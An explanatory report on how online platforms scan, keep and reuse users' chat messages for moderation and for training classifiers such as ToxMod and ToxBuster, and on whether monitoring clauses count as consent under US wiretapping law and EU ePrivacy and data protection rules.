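# Using monitored chat logs with language models: consent, de-identification and where the data may go

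## How a platform collects, scans and reuses chat

Online platforms where people talk to one another, such as games, messaging services and social networks, usually keep some record of what users write, and often of what they say aloud. They search these records, mostly by machine, for harassment, threats, fraud and the grooming of children. Most disclose this in a monitoring clause, a passage in the terms of service or privacy policy stating that the platform may read, record or analyse users' messages. For example, Activision, which publishes the Call of Duty shooting games, reserves the right in its *Privacy Policy* to "monitor and/or record your game play and communications", both text and voice.

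The platform searches messages with a classifier, a model that assigns a message or conversation to a category such as harassment or harmless. Building a classifier requires examples, and the platform's own log is the obvious source. A company that collected messages to enforce its rules therefore soon has a reason to use them for other purposes, such as training its next model or supplying a university research team. Using data for a purpose other than the one the company collected it for is called secondary use.

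Anyone who holds such logs faces three questions. Is it enough that users accepted the terms? Can the platform make the logs anonymous? If it does all the processing in house, so that no message reaches another company's systems or staff, does that settle the privacy concern?

Companies use terms about anonymity loosely, so the terms need careful definition. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. De-identification means removing or replacing details that point to a person, whether or not this fully succeeds. Replacing account names with codes is pseudonymisation, because someone with the right separate information can still link the codes to people. Anonymisation is a much stronger claim. It means that nobody can identify the people in the data by any means reasonably likely to be used.

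A hypothetical mid-sized platform carries 10 million messages a day, and 1% of them, or 100,000, break its rules. It also keeps a sample of 2 million messages from 100,000 users, an average of 20 each, for training and research.

### From sending to deletion

When a player on this platform types an insult and presses enter, the message goes, along with other data, to a server that belongs to either the platform or the company supplying its chat system. Unity, which supplies chat software to game developers, always collects a user ID defined by the developer, a device ID and a truncated IP address (the number that locates a device on the internet, with its end removed). The server also records the time and the channel. The platform can use the user ID to connect the insult to the player's account, which can contain personal details. Activision, for example, collects a name, an email address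 and a date of birth at registration.

The classifier then scores the message. Text can be scored before it is delivered. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, filters an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, each within milliseconds, and blocks what breaks its rules (Roblox, 2025). Outlook Respawn reported that in 2026 Roblox also began rewriting some messages before delivery, so that "Hurry tf up!" arrives as "Hurry up!" with a notice to everyone in the chat. Speech is heard before it can be scored, because Roblox's voice classifier takes up to 15 seconds.

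When offences are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless messages than offending ones. Suppose the invented platform's classifier catches 90% of offending messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the false positive rate Roblox gives for its voice classifier. Every day it flags 90,000 offending messages and 99,000 harmless ones, so more than half of the flagged messages are harmless. Offences may be even rarer on real platforms. Roblox detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content users uploaded between February and December 2024. At that rate, the invented platform would have 1,000 offending messages a day and still about 100,000 false alarms.

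Some flagged messages go to a human moderator, usually with the surrounding conversation, including bystanders' messages. Roblox estimates that moderating its chat by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock, and it reserves its human reviewers for rare cases, complex investigations and appeals. User complaints bring in more messages, but according to a Call of Duty (2024) progress report, only one in five users reported the disruptive behaviour that the game's voice moderation found. This gives platforms a fair argument for scanning everyone's chat instead of waiting for complaints.

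If the moderator, or the software acting alone, finds a violation, the sender gets a warning, temporarily loses access to chat or loses the account. The penalty creates a second record, which can outlast the message. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) lists over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million enforcements across voice, text and usernames in roughly a year. If a player appeals, another reviewer checks the message, so the platform has to keep the evidence until then.

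How long the data is kept after that varies widely. The periods below come from Roblox's *How can I stay safe while using voice chat?*, Bungie's *Voice Moderation in Marathon* on its shooting game, the consent notice for Unity's Safe Voice moderation tool, and Modulate, a company that analyses voice chat for game publishers.

| Company | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox | Voice recordings without a reported or detected violation | 7 days |
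| Bungie | Voice audio | 35 days, longer if the law requires |
| Bungie | Transcript and metadata of a violation | As long as the purposes in its privacy policy require |
| Modulate | Voice clips, transcripts, detected emotions, state of the game | 35 days by default |
| Modulate | Profile of the player | Up to 3 years after the player was last online |
| Unity | Voice data in identifiable form, for training models | 12 months |

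Bungie may still have a transcript of a player's audio after erasing the recording. Closing an account does not always remove all of a player's data either. Activision deletes personal information when a player leaves, except what it needs to resolve disputes or enforce its terms, and copies can remain in its backups for about a month.

### Running a model and training one

Companies describe two different operations as using AI on chat. The first, inference, means running a finished model on a message to get an output, such as a score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference doesn't require keeping the message afterwards, though most platforms do for a time.

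Training changes the model's parameters. The software runs the model on a stored message that somebody has marked with the right answer, called a label. It measures how far the model's output is from the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of messages. Training therefore requires a large collection of stored messages and people to label them, often months after the conversations ended.

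ToxBuster, a classifier for game chat, uses chat differently in training and in live use. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) developed it with the publisher Ubisoft and describe it in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*. For training they took 95,612 lines of chat from Rainbow Six Siege and 99,371 from For Honor, favouring matches with a lot of chat or a reported player. Three annotators labelled every line, and the majority vote decided the final label. In live use, the model works without annotators. It takes the current line, as much of the earlier chat as fits, and three fields for the speaker, the team and whether the line went to teammates or everyone. The current speaker is always player 0, and the others are numbered by team and by how recently they typed, so the model can tell speakers apart without account names.

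Training ToxBuster on outside text would have let Ubisoft avoid using its players' chat, but the classifier would have performed worse. A version trained on comments from news sites scored about 67 out of 100 on Rainbow Six Siege chat, while the version trained on that game's chat scored 85. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier for game chat needs to be trained on recent game chat.

On the invented platform, the two operations differ mainly in how much people read. Inference covers 10 million messages a day, and no one reads the great majority of them. If the platform labelled its kept sample as Ubisoft did, annotators would do 6 million readings of messages from 100,000 people, most of whom had probably never broken a rule.

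Moderation also produces labels as a by-product. When a Roblox user wins an appeal, the company adds the message to its training data so that the classifier will judge similar messages correctly. Roblox also takes training examples from abuse reports. The insult from the invented platform could be added to such data as an example of harmless banter. Companies tend to present this reuse as part of moderation. Roblox includes the training of detection systems among the "safety and moderation purposes" of its voice recordings, and Unity asks players for a single consent to both moderation and model training.

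Outside researchers are the last to get access to chat data, if the platform gives it to them at all. Yang and colleagues published ToxBuster's code but withheld the Ubisoft chat for legal and privacy reasons. Roblox offers no technical channel for requesting chat data, so researchers at two Arizona universities recorded video of the chat window during 336 hours of play on public servers and converted it to text. Roblox's deletion schedules do not cover the resulting copy, which contains about two million messages from 105,214 users, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*.

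### Call of Duty's voice moderation

In Call of Duty, an outside company, Modulate, scans voice chat for Activision with its product ToxMod. Activision uses Microsoft's Community Sift for text. A test version of ToxMod started in North America on 30 August 2023, in Modern Warfare II and Warzone. The rest of the world, except the Asia-Pacific region, followed on 10 November 2023 with the release of Modern Warfare III (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*). ToxMod handled only English at first. It later added Spanish and Portuguese, then French and German in October 2024 (Call of Duty, 2024, *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*). A year later, Activision announced Italian and an extension to Australia and New Zealand.

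Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, describes ToxMod's method as triage. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains in *Hearing the Problem* that the software first checks for rough signals, such as shouting, crying or a player who has gone unusually quiet, and runs a full analysis only where it finds them. In her fictional example, a Call of Duty moderator then receives a recording and a transcript, while the system temporarily restricts the speaker's chat. ToxMod cannot ban anyone by itself. TechSpot reported that Activision decides whether to warn or mute a player, and bans only after repeated offences.

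Modulate often analyses speech on the player's device and sends only flagged clips to its servers, but some of its customers prefer to send all the audio. In that case, Modulate says, nobody can open the harmless conversations before they are deleted. The publisher's moderators can open the flagged ones, and so can Modulate's support staff when debugging or correcting errors.

Each clip comes with a partial IP address, the state of the game and facts about the group, such as whether the speakers are friends. The profile, which is kept longer, contains the player's rough location, past penalties and a list of other players they have interacted with. It also has three estimates by Modulate's models: the player's most frequent language, the probability that the player is underage, and the probability that others hear the voice as female. A player who has never broken a rule can have such a profile.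 The profile's ID codes, which Modulate calls anonymous, are pseudonymous in the stricter vocabulary, because a moderation team has to be able to trace a code to an account to mute the right person.

Modulate says in its privacy policy that it processes players' data strictly on its customers' instructions, but this does not rule out secondary use. In describing its data practices, Modulate mentions players who opt out of having their data "used for training to improve Modulate's services", which implies that other players' data may be used this way. Activision also allows its vendors to use players' information to "occasionally improve" what they provide. Modulate works for other publishers too, including Rockstar Games, which names Modulate in its *Voice Chat Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online FAQ* as the company through which it monitors voice chat.

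Morrier and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology obtained ToxMod's results for a sample of matches in one game mode during the first month after the November release. The sample covered 8.8 million players and 15.6 million matches, with 207 million observations, each of one player in one match. They counted a player as toxic in a match if ToxMod had flagged at least one of the player's voice interactions as toxic, so one outburst counted the same as twenty minutes of abuse. The flags were the software's classifications, whether or not a moderator later agreed. By this measure, 0.037% of the observations were toxic, about one in 2,700. ToxMod did not detect abuse in other languages, so the true rate was probably higher.

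The records in that study also included each player's skill level, companions and recent reports, because the researchers wanted to predict who would be worth monitoring in the next match. That purpose is at least close to moderation, but others are further from it. Modulate has analysed two months of North American Warzone voice chat, from December 2025 to February 2026, to see whether friendly talk is associated with longer play. *Activision Patent Trains NPC Trash Talk on Player Voice Chat* (Mercer, 2026) describes an Activision patent filing for computer-controlled opponents that learn their taunts from recordings of players. Companies patent many things they never build, and nothing confirms that Activision plans to build this.

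### Public chat, private messages and chatbots

Scanning is easiest to defend in public game chat, because the lines are short (3.2 words on average in Ubisoft's Rainbow Six Siege data) and go to strangers, any of whom may be recording. Activision warns players that whatever they reveal in a chat room or other public forum is publicly viewable. But a game may have several channels with different audiences. Bungie, for example, moderates Crew Chat, the channel for a player's own team, and applies its rules there even when the crew is private.

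People who send private messages choose the recipients and expect no one else to read them. Some services enforce this with end-to-end encryption, which allows only the participants' devices to decode what they send each other. Discord's *Data Privacy* pages list it for audio and video. A company can't read end-to-end encrypted content on its servers, so it can't scan it there or build a training set from the traffic. It can still run a classifier on the device or wait until a participant reports a message.

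A chatbot user is talking to the company's own model, so running the model on every message is the service the user asked for, and objecting to that would make little sense. The concern is instead whether the company stores the conversation, lets its staff read it or trains on it. People also write to chatbots in whole paragraphs about their health, work and families, so a single conversation can identify its author, or a relative who never used the service, even with no account name attached.

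## When a monitoring clause counts as consent in the United States

A platform that scans chat between its users may be breaking US wiretapping laws, which were written for telephones but which courts now apply to online messages. Companies usually argue in defence that users consented, and cite their monitoring clause as evidence. Whether the clause is enough depends on how clearly it described what the company did and on where the users live, because some states require more than federal law does.

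### The federal Wiretap Act

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, intercepting means acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". The definition doesn't require a human reader, so running a classifier on a message can count as interception even if nobody ever sees the message. Contents include the words of a player's insult but generally not the time or channel in which it was sent.

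Courts usually apply the Wiretap Act only to messages captured in transit. It covers a filter that scores a message before delivery. Searching the stored log a month later mostly falls under a separate law, the Stored Communications Act. But the Wiretap Act also forbids people to use contents that they know, or have reason to know, came from an illegal interception. A company that captured its chat unlawfully therefore can't make it lawful to train a model on that chat by waiting a few months.

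The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the law, lists penalties of up to five years in prison and, for organisations, fines of up to $500,000. Under the damages section that OpenJurist reproduces, a user who sues can recover actual damages plus the company's profits from the violation, $100 for each day of violation, or $10,000, whichever is largest.

Consent is the exception that matters most to platforms. A private company may intercept a communication if one of the parties has agreed beforehand. When one player insults another, those two players are the parties, so valid consent from either protects the platform under federal law.

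A company may also intercept a communication to which it is itself a party. This covers much of what a chatbot company does, since the user is writing to the company's own system. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this exception to a browser extension that checks websites for its users. The plaintiffs had accused the extension's owner of eavesdropping on their searches. Jordan Joachim, a class-action lawyer, reports that they lost because they never convincingly explained how the extension could work without sending its owner some of their browsing data. Neither exception applies if the company intercepts the message in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy).

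Under two further exceptions, the staff and agents of a company that carries other people's messages may intercept a message when this is a necessary part of providing the service or of protecting the company's rights or property. Blocking scams and malware fits that description fairly well, but blocking insults fits it less clearly. The rule for speech is stricter, because a company that offers voice communication to the public may monitor it at random only for quality checks. A game publisher that sampled voice chat at random to find training examples might therefore fall outside these exceptions.

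The second exception covers equipment that the provider uses in the ordinary course of its business, and courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Some limit it to interception that helps to transmit the message or is incidental to transmitting it, while others extend it to any legitimate business purpose. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against RingCentral, whose phone system transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. As Farley and Saladrigas (2026) explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, the judge considered the analysis essential to a product that RingCentral sells as an AI-powered communications platform, and applied the exception on either reading. A platform that advertises moderated chat could make the same argument for its filter, but it would have more trouble arguing that building a training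 set is part of delivering messages.

The Act also lets anyone intercept electronic messages on a system set up so that the general public can readily access them. This exception may cover an open text lobby, but it doesn't cover private messages. It probably doesn't cover speech either, because the Act classes transmitted speech as wire communication and the exception applies only to electronic communication.

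### California's rule that everyone must consent

Several states require the consent of every party, and most of the litigation over AI and chat has taken place in California. The California Penal Code's *Section 631* (2023), part of the state's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act, punishes anyone who reads a message in transit, or tries to learn its meaning, "without the consent of all parties to the communication". Section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. A conversation is not confidential if the people in it can reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it, so section 632 does not cover most public game chat. Section 631 is not limited to confidential communications.

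The all-party rule is easier to meet on a closed platform. Everyone in the invented platform's chat has an account and has accepted the same terms, so a valid clause would count as consent from both sender and recipient. An email provider can't rely on this, because many of the people who write to its users have never accepted its terms. Voice chat has the same problem to a lesser extent, because a microphone may pick up a flatmate or a younger brother who has no account.

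Under the section that FindLaw reproduces, a person whose rights a company has violated can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damage. Suppose a tenth of the 100,000 people in the invented platform's sample live in California. Damages would be $50 million if a court counted one violation per person, or $1 billion if it counted each message, at 20 per person.

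Businesses have asked the state to narrow the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026), an analysis of a bill to do so, quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that the number of suits against California businesses grew from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. Most of these suits concern advertising trackers on websites and have little to do with chat. As introduced, the bill would have ended private suits, including those over wiretapping and eavesdropping, wherever the company had a commercial business purpose. The law firm Fenwick reports that this version stalled. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed a much narrower one, which blocks private suits only under the provision on collecting addressing data, such as IP addresses. According to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*, he also urged legislators to extend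 the ban to other claims about website tracking. For now, users can still sue a company for reading or recording their messages.

### Calhoun v. Google

The leading recent decision on consent through terms of service, Calhoun v. Google, is about web browsing. The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser without turning on Sync, a feature that stores bookmarks, passwords and browsing data in a Google account. Google had promised in Chrome's privacy notice that it would not receive personal details saved in the browser unless the user turned Sync on. The plaintiffs say that Chrome sent Google their browsing history, IP addresses and cookie identifiers anyway. Google did not deny collecting the data, but argued that the plaintiffs had all accepted its general privacy policy, which disclosed that it collects data from sites that use its services.

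The trial judge agreed with Google. After a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing with expert witnesses, she found that Google received nearly all of this data whichever browser a person used, and concluded that the general policy governed, not Chrome's notice. The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision in August 2024 in *Calhoun v. Google* (full text on FindLaw).

Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the company has to prove that the user consented. Consent may be express or implied, but it must be actual, which means that the company's disclosures must "explicitly notify" users of the practice in dispute. The consent covers only that practice or "substantially the same conduct".

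The court judged the disclosures by what a reasonable user would have understood. This user has the sophistication of the general public and lacks "the skill of an experienced business lawyer". Under that test, expert evidence about which browsers transmit which data was irrelevant, because Google's disclosures did not depend on what other browsers do. If a user could plausibly read a disclosure as not covering the practice, the company has not obtained consent. The test does help companies by not requiring them to show that each user read the terms. Few people do, so such a requirement would defeat almost every monitoring clause.

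A specific promise can defeat a general disclosure because a reasonable user reads the two together. In Calhoun, the Ninth Circuit compared two of its earlier cases about Facebook. In 2018 it had accepted Facebook's general terms as consent to tracking on other websites, since Facebook had promised nothing to the contrary. In 2020 it let a similar suit proceed because Facebook had stated in its Help Center that it would not receive this information once a user logged out. Calhoun was closer to the 2020 case because of Google's promise about Sync. The court sent the question of consent back for trial without finding that Google had broken the law.

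The same problem could arise if the invented platform's chat settings included the line "only you and your friends can see these messages". Users could reasonably believe it, even if the terms of service plainly covered all messages.

The plaintiffs in *Calhoun v. Google* are now pursuing their own claims. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of a class because it would have had to examine consent person by person. This considerably reduces Google's potential liability, since statutory damages become very large only when thousands or millions of people claim them together. On 2 June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the plaintiffs' federal wiretap claim (*Calhoun v. Google*, 2026). Google had argued that the website that installed its code was a party to each communication and had consented. The judge held that installing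 the code did not by itself show that website developers knew of the interception and agreed to it. She also read the ordinary-course exception narrowly, reasoning that Google's collection may have served its advertising business but did not help carry messages between the user and the website. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so Google can still contest the facts.

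### The Gmail rulings

Much of the test in Calhoun comes from an earlier dispute over Gmail. Google's software used to scan emails to choose advertisements and build profiles of users. Gmail users sued, as did people who had only written to them. In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case. The Ninth Circuit later took the requirement of actual consent and the phrase "explicitly notify" from her ruling.

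Google's terms at the time reserved a right to screen content. Koh read this as a right to look for objectionable material, and held that consent to this screening was not consent to scanning for advertising, which the plaintiffs had described as a separate process. She also rejected the argument that people who don't use Gmail consent to scanning just by emailing a Gmail address.

This is the closest precedent for secondary use of moderation logs, which platforms also collect under a right to look for objectionable material. The comparison isn't perfect, because training a harassment filter is much closer to screening than advertising is. In 2014 Koh declined to certify a class of Gmail plaintiffs because consent varied from person to person, the same problem that later stopped the Calhoun class. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop scanning Gmail for advertising.

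### When the vendor can train on the conversation

Many platforms send their chat to another company for analysis, as Activision does with Modulate. California courts accept that a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, and that a business may use a tool, such as a recorder, to keep a record of its own calls. The courts disagree about when an AI vendor stops being the business's tool and becomes an outsider. Some judges treat the vendor as an outsider only if it actually uses the conversations for its own purposes, while others do so if it is merely capable of that use.

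The best-known ruling of the second kind is Ambriz v. Google, from February 2025. People who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over Google software that transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the customer service agent. Google pointed out that its contracts barred it from training models on the calls without its business customer's permission. Judge Rita Lin let the California claims proceed anyway, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls to improve its models, but she did not decide whether it had done so.

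A federal court in San Diego followed the capability test in November 2025, in a case against Invoca, whose software analyses customer calls. Farley and Saladrigas note that the judge acknowledged the split, and that the plaintiff had alleged actual use as well as capability. Section 631 punishes reading a message and using its contents as separate acts, so supporters of the test can argue that reading alone should be enough. But almost any company that hosts software could technically use what passes through it. Under this test, a contract that forbids the vendor to train on chat might not protect the platform, even if the vendor kept to it.

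Vendors have also had some success. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company Converse in a suit over the chat window on its website, which an outside company ran. The plaintiff had no evidence that the vendor had read her messages or tried to, and the law firm Fisher Phillips took the decision to mean that a mere ability to read them is not enough. The decision does not quite settle the question in Ambriz, because it depended on whether the vendor had read anything at all, and the plaintiff had reached the stage where she needed proof. In the call-centre cases, the software clearly processes what callers say, and the dispute is over whether it is listening for the vendor or for the company that hired the vendor.

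More suits have followed, but so far they rest only on allegations. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but alleges that nobody told her another company was receiving the call and keeping it to improve its models. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that it uses conversations for its own purposes. A second suit concerns the meeting notetaker Granola. Federal law generally requires only one party's consent, and the customer who switched on the notetaker had consented. The plaintiff argues that this consent doesn't protect Granola because the recording broke California law and so fell under the federal exception for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose.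 If courts accepted that argument, the exception would in effect bring the stricter state rule into federal law.

The monitoring clause matters more for game chat than in any of these cases. A restaurant is a party to the call, so its vendor can claim to be the restaurant's tool. When two players talk to each other, the invented platform is not a party, so its vendor gains little by being the platform's tool. Both companies have to rely on the players' consent or on the exceptions for providers.

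### Why the Gemini suit failed at first

A court may dismiss a user's case for failure to show harm, even if the user has a good argument about consent. In Thele v. Google, two users alleged that Google once asked people to opt in to its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and later switched them on by default. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users had not shown that Gemini had harmed them, as reported in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

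The problem was standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete harm. The users had listed the kinds of financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" seen. According to Vivian Wen, another class-action lawyer, the court objected that they identified no personal data that Gemini had actually accessed or used. The court also refused to consider an order against Google, since the users could remove any future risk by switching the feature off.

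Wise did not decide whether leaving a default setting unchanged counts as consent. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had since filed amended claims, which remain allegations.

A player who knew only that a platform's AI features were switched on would face the same difficulty. A player who could prove that an annotator had read a particular private message would be in a much stronger position, but players can rarely find this out. Other courts may also be more willing to hear such claims. The Illinois judge in the RingCentral case accepted that secretly listening to a caller was a concrete harm, although the caller then lost on the ordinary-course exception. Bleicher and Landis suspect that the woman in the SoundHound case relied only on state law in order to stay in California's state courts,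 where standing can be easier to establish.

### OpenAI's terms and users under 18

In a San Diego case, a ChatGPT user alleges that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI argues that she consented to terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In August 2026, the company asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the suit, and the request was pending when MediaPost reported it.

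Being a party to the conversation helps OpenAI less here, because the complaint is about what reached two companies that were not parties. Under the test in Calhoun, OpenAI would have to show that a reasonable person would understand "third parties" to include an advertising company that receives the text of a prompt. A user might equally have taken the phrase to mean the firms that host OpenAI's servers. The answer may depend on the rest of the policy, including any promise about advertising.

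A suit filed on 13 October 2026 goes further, arguing that ChatGPT's terms are void for anyone under 18. A parent brought it on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes the argument. Under California's Family Code, a minor cannot "give a delegation of power" or make a contract about personal property outside the minor's immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs say that clicking "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms was such a contract and so never had legal effect. They also cite a rule that a child's assurance that a parent has agreed does not count as the parent's consent. They seek a share of OpenAI, among other remedies, and want to represent everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and has used ChatGPT since November 2022, whatever age the person gave.

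No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI had not answered them in the documents Bot Mutiny reviewed. The plaintiffs' argument is hard to make because California generally allows minors to make contracts and cancel them later, which protects them much less than treating the contracts as void. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument from minors whose names and pictures Facebook had used in advertisements.

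If the theory did succeed, it would matter a great deal to game companies, because many of their players are children. A platform could still argue that a teenager who saw a clear notice and kept chatting had given implied consent, since consent to interception does not require a contract. It could also rely on the exceptions for providers, but neither argument would do much to justify using the logs for training or research.

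### Three clauses for one platform

The invented platform could word its monitoring clause in three ways. The shortest is "We may monitor communications." The second is "Our software scans all messages, including private ones, for breaches of our rules, and our moderators review what it flags." The third adds a sentence to the second: "We and our moderation vendor also use stored messages to train software that detects abuse, and we share them with university researchers who study online behaviour."

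No court has ruled on these exact words. The table gives the probable result for an adult user, assuming the platform presents the clause clearly and has promised nothing different elsewhere.

| Clause | The platform's own scanning | Scanning by a vendor | Training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We may monitor" | Probably covered in public chat, doubtful in private messages | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
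| Names automated scanning | Probably covered | Uncertain, worse if the vendor can use the data for itself | Arguable for training the filter, probably not covered for research |
| Also names training, research and vendors | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered for the uses it names |

The first clause is close to the right Activision reserves to "monitor and/or record" communications. A reasonable user could take it to mean that a moderator may look into a complaint, not that software reads 10 million messages a day. This may not matter much in public text chat, because the conversation is hardly confidential and the federal exception for publicly accessible systems may apply. For private messages, the platform would have to rely more on the clause. Farley and Saladrigas warn that a standard notice that a call "may be recorded" may not be enough when another company is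 analysing the call live, and "may monitor" is no more informative.

The second clause describes the particular conduct, as Calhoun requires. It also fits the view of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, given in *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, that notice can imply consent under the federal Act where the interception protects people or institutions and goes no further than necessary. Scanning for threats and grooming comes reasonably close to meeting those conditions, provided that moderators read only what the software flags.

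A court could decide either way on whether the second clause covers training. The platform would argue that improving the filter is substantially the same conduct as running it. A user could cite the Gmail ruling and reply that agreeing to a scan lasting milliseconds is different from agreeing to let three annotators read the message months later. Copying a lawfully stored message into a training set is probably not a new interception, which is a technical point in the platform's favour. But the user could also sue for breach of contract or invasion of privacy, and the limits on consent in Calhoun apply to those claims. Sharing the sample with a university is even further removed from looking for breaches of the rules than training is.

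The third clause would probably cover the training and research it names, but a court would hold the platform to the clause's exact wording. A user's agreement to training for "software that detects abuse" does not cover training computer-controlled opponents to learn taunts from players' voices. The vendor may train its abuse detector on the messages, but it could use them for a product that predicts how long customers will keep playing only if the clause included that use. Messages that users sent before the platform added the new wording raise a separate problem. A flatmate whose voice came through a player's microphone has not accepted any of the three clauses.

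## When European law lets a platform scan messages

A clearly worded monitoring clause can resolve much of the legal problem in the United States, but it does far less in the European Union. A platform there has to satisfy two laws, and accepting terms of service seldom counts as consent under either.

The ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002, requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting messages "without the consent of the users concerned", unless national legislation permits it. The plural "users" suggests that the people at both ends must consent, much like California's all-party rule. The Directive also protects traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when, which the US Wiretap Act mostly doesn't cover.

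The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any processing of personal data and requires the company to have one of six legal grounds. Messages on the invented platform are personal data because each one belongs to an account. If the ePrivacy Directive also covers a private message, the company still needs the consent that the Directive requires, whatever its GDPR ground. If the Directive doesn't cover the chat, only the GDPR applies.

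### Which chat the ePrivacy Directive covers

Until 21 December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive covered telephone and internet companies but not messaging apps. On that date, a new definition of communications services took effect, set out in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), known as the European Electronic Communications Code. It includes services that let people exchange messages interactively with a finite number of others whom the sender chooses. This covers email, messaging services and group chats, but not social networks or blogs. The service must normally be provided in exchange for payment, but users' data or their viewing of advertisements can count as payment, so free games are not exempt.

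On the invented platform, a message from one player to a friend clearly meets this definition. A message in a public lobby probably doesn't, because the sender doesn't control who is in the lobby. Team chat is harder to classify. A message to four teammates reaches a finite number of people, but the matchmaking software may have picked them. If the player invited all four, the channel works like any other group chat and the Directive probably applies.

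The Code makes an exception for chat that is a minor and purely ancillary feature of another service and can't technically be used without that service. A channel in an online game could qualify, depending on its features. But the Code says that the exception should be read narrowly, and that a feature is minor if it is of very limited use to people and they barely use it. A chess app with a few preset greetings might qualify. A platform that carries 10 million messages a day would struggle to argue that its players barely use the chat.

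The games industry has wanted a clearer rule. In *VGE considerations on the ePR trialogue discussions*, Video Games Europe (2023) welcomed a draft recital under which a channel "open to all persons playing the game" would not count as interpersonal communication. The recital was part of a proposed regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive, but the proposal never became law, and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. The recital suggests how governments understood public lobbies, but it would not have covered private channels.

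Conversations with a chatbot probably fall outside the Directive too, since only one human takes part. This is somewhat arguable, because the Code includes communications between a company and a person.

A platform that wants to scan private messages for insults therefore needs real consent from the sender and the recipient, or a national law that allows the scanning. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of email in 2006. They accepted virus and spam filters as part of keeping the service secure, but said providers need consent to search for other kinds of content. A platform can still act on complaints, because a player who reports a threatening message is a user under the Directive and may show it to a moderator.

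### The exemption for detecting child sexual abuse

The new definition had a side effect for several companies that scanned private messages for images of child sexual abuse. They had previously needed to comply only with the GDPR, but from 21 December 2020 the confidentiality rule also applied. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while some others continued. As a result, according to *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, reports from EU accounts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 58% within 18 weeks.

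In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption from the confidentiality rule to let companies resume scanning messages until a permanent law was ready. The Commission proposed that law in May 2022, but governments and Parliament could not agree on it, and in 2024 they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

The Commission then asked to extend the exemption by two years. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, to support an extension only to August 2027 and with a narrower scope, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. Governments insisted on the Commission's version, and the talks failed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European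 Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

On 4 April Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway. Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* that the Commission would not comment on whether this was legal. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that the scanning risked breaching EU law. The recitals of the revived exemption support that view. According to them, without an exemption or a national law, providers can no longer rely on the GDPR alone for this scanning.

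The exemption was revived through an unusual procedure in which governments sent the text back to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, a proposal passes unless an absolute majority of all members, currently 360, votes to reject or amend it. Members first agreed to fast-track the vote, by 331 to 304 with 11 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained. The votes to reject were a majority of those cast but 46 short of the number required.

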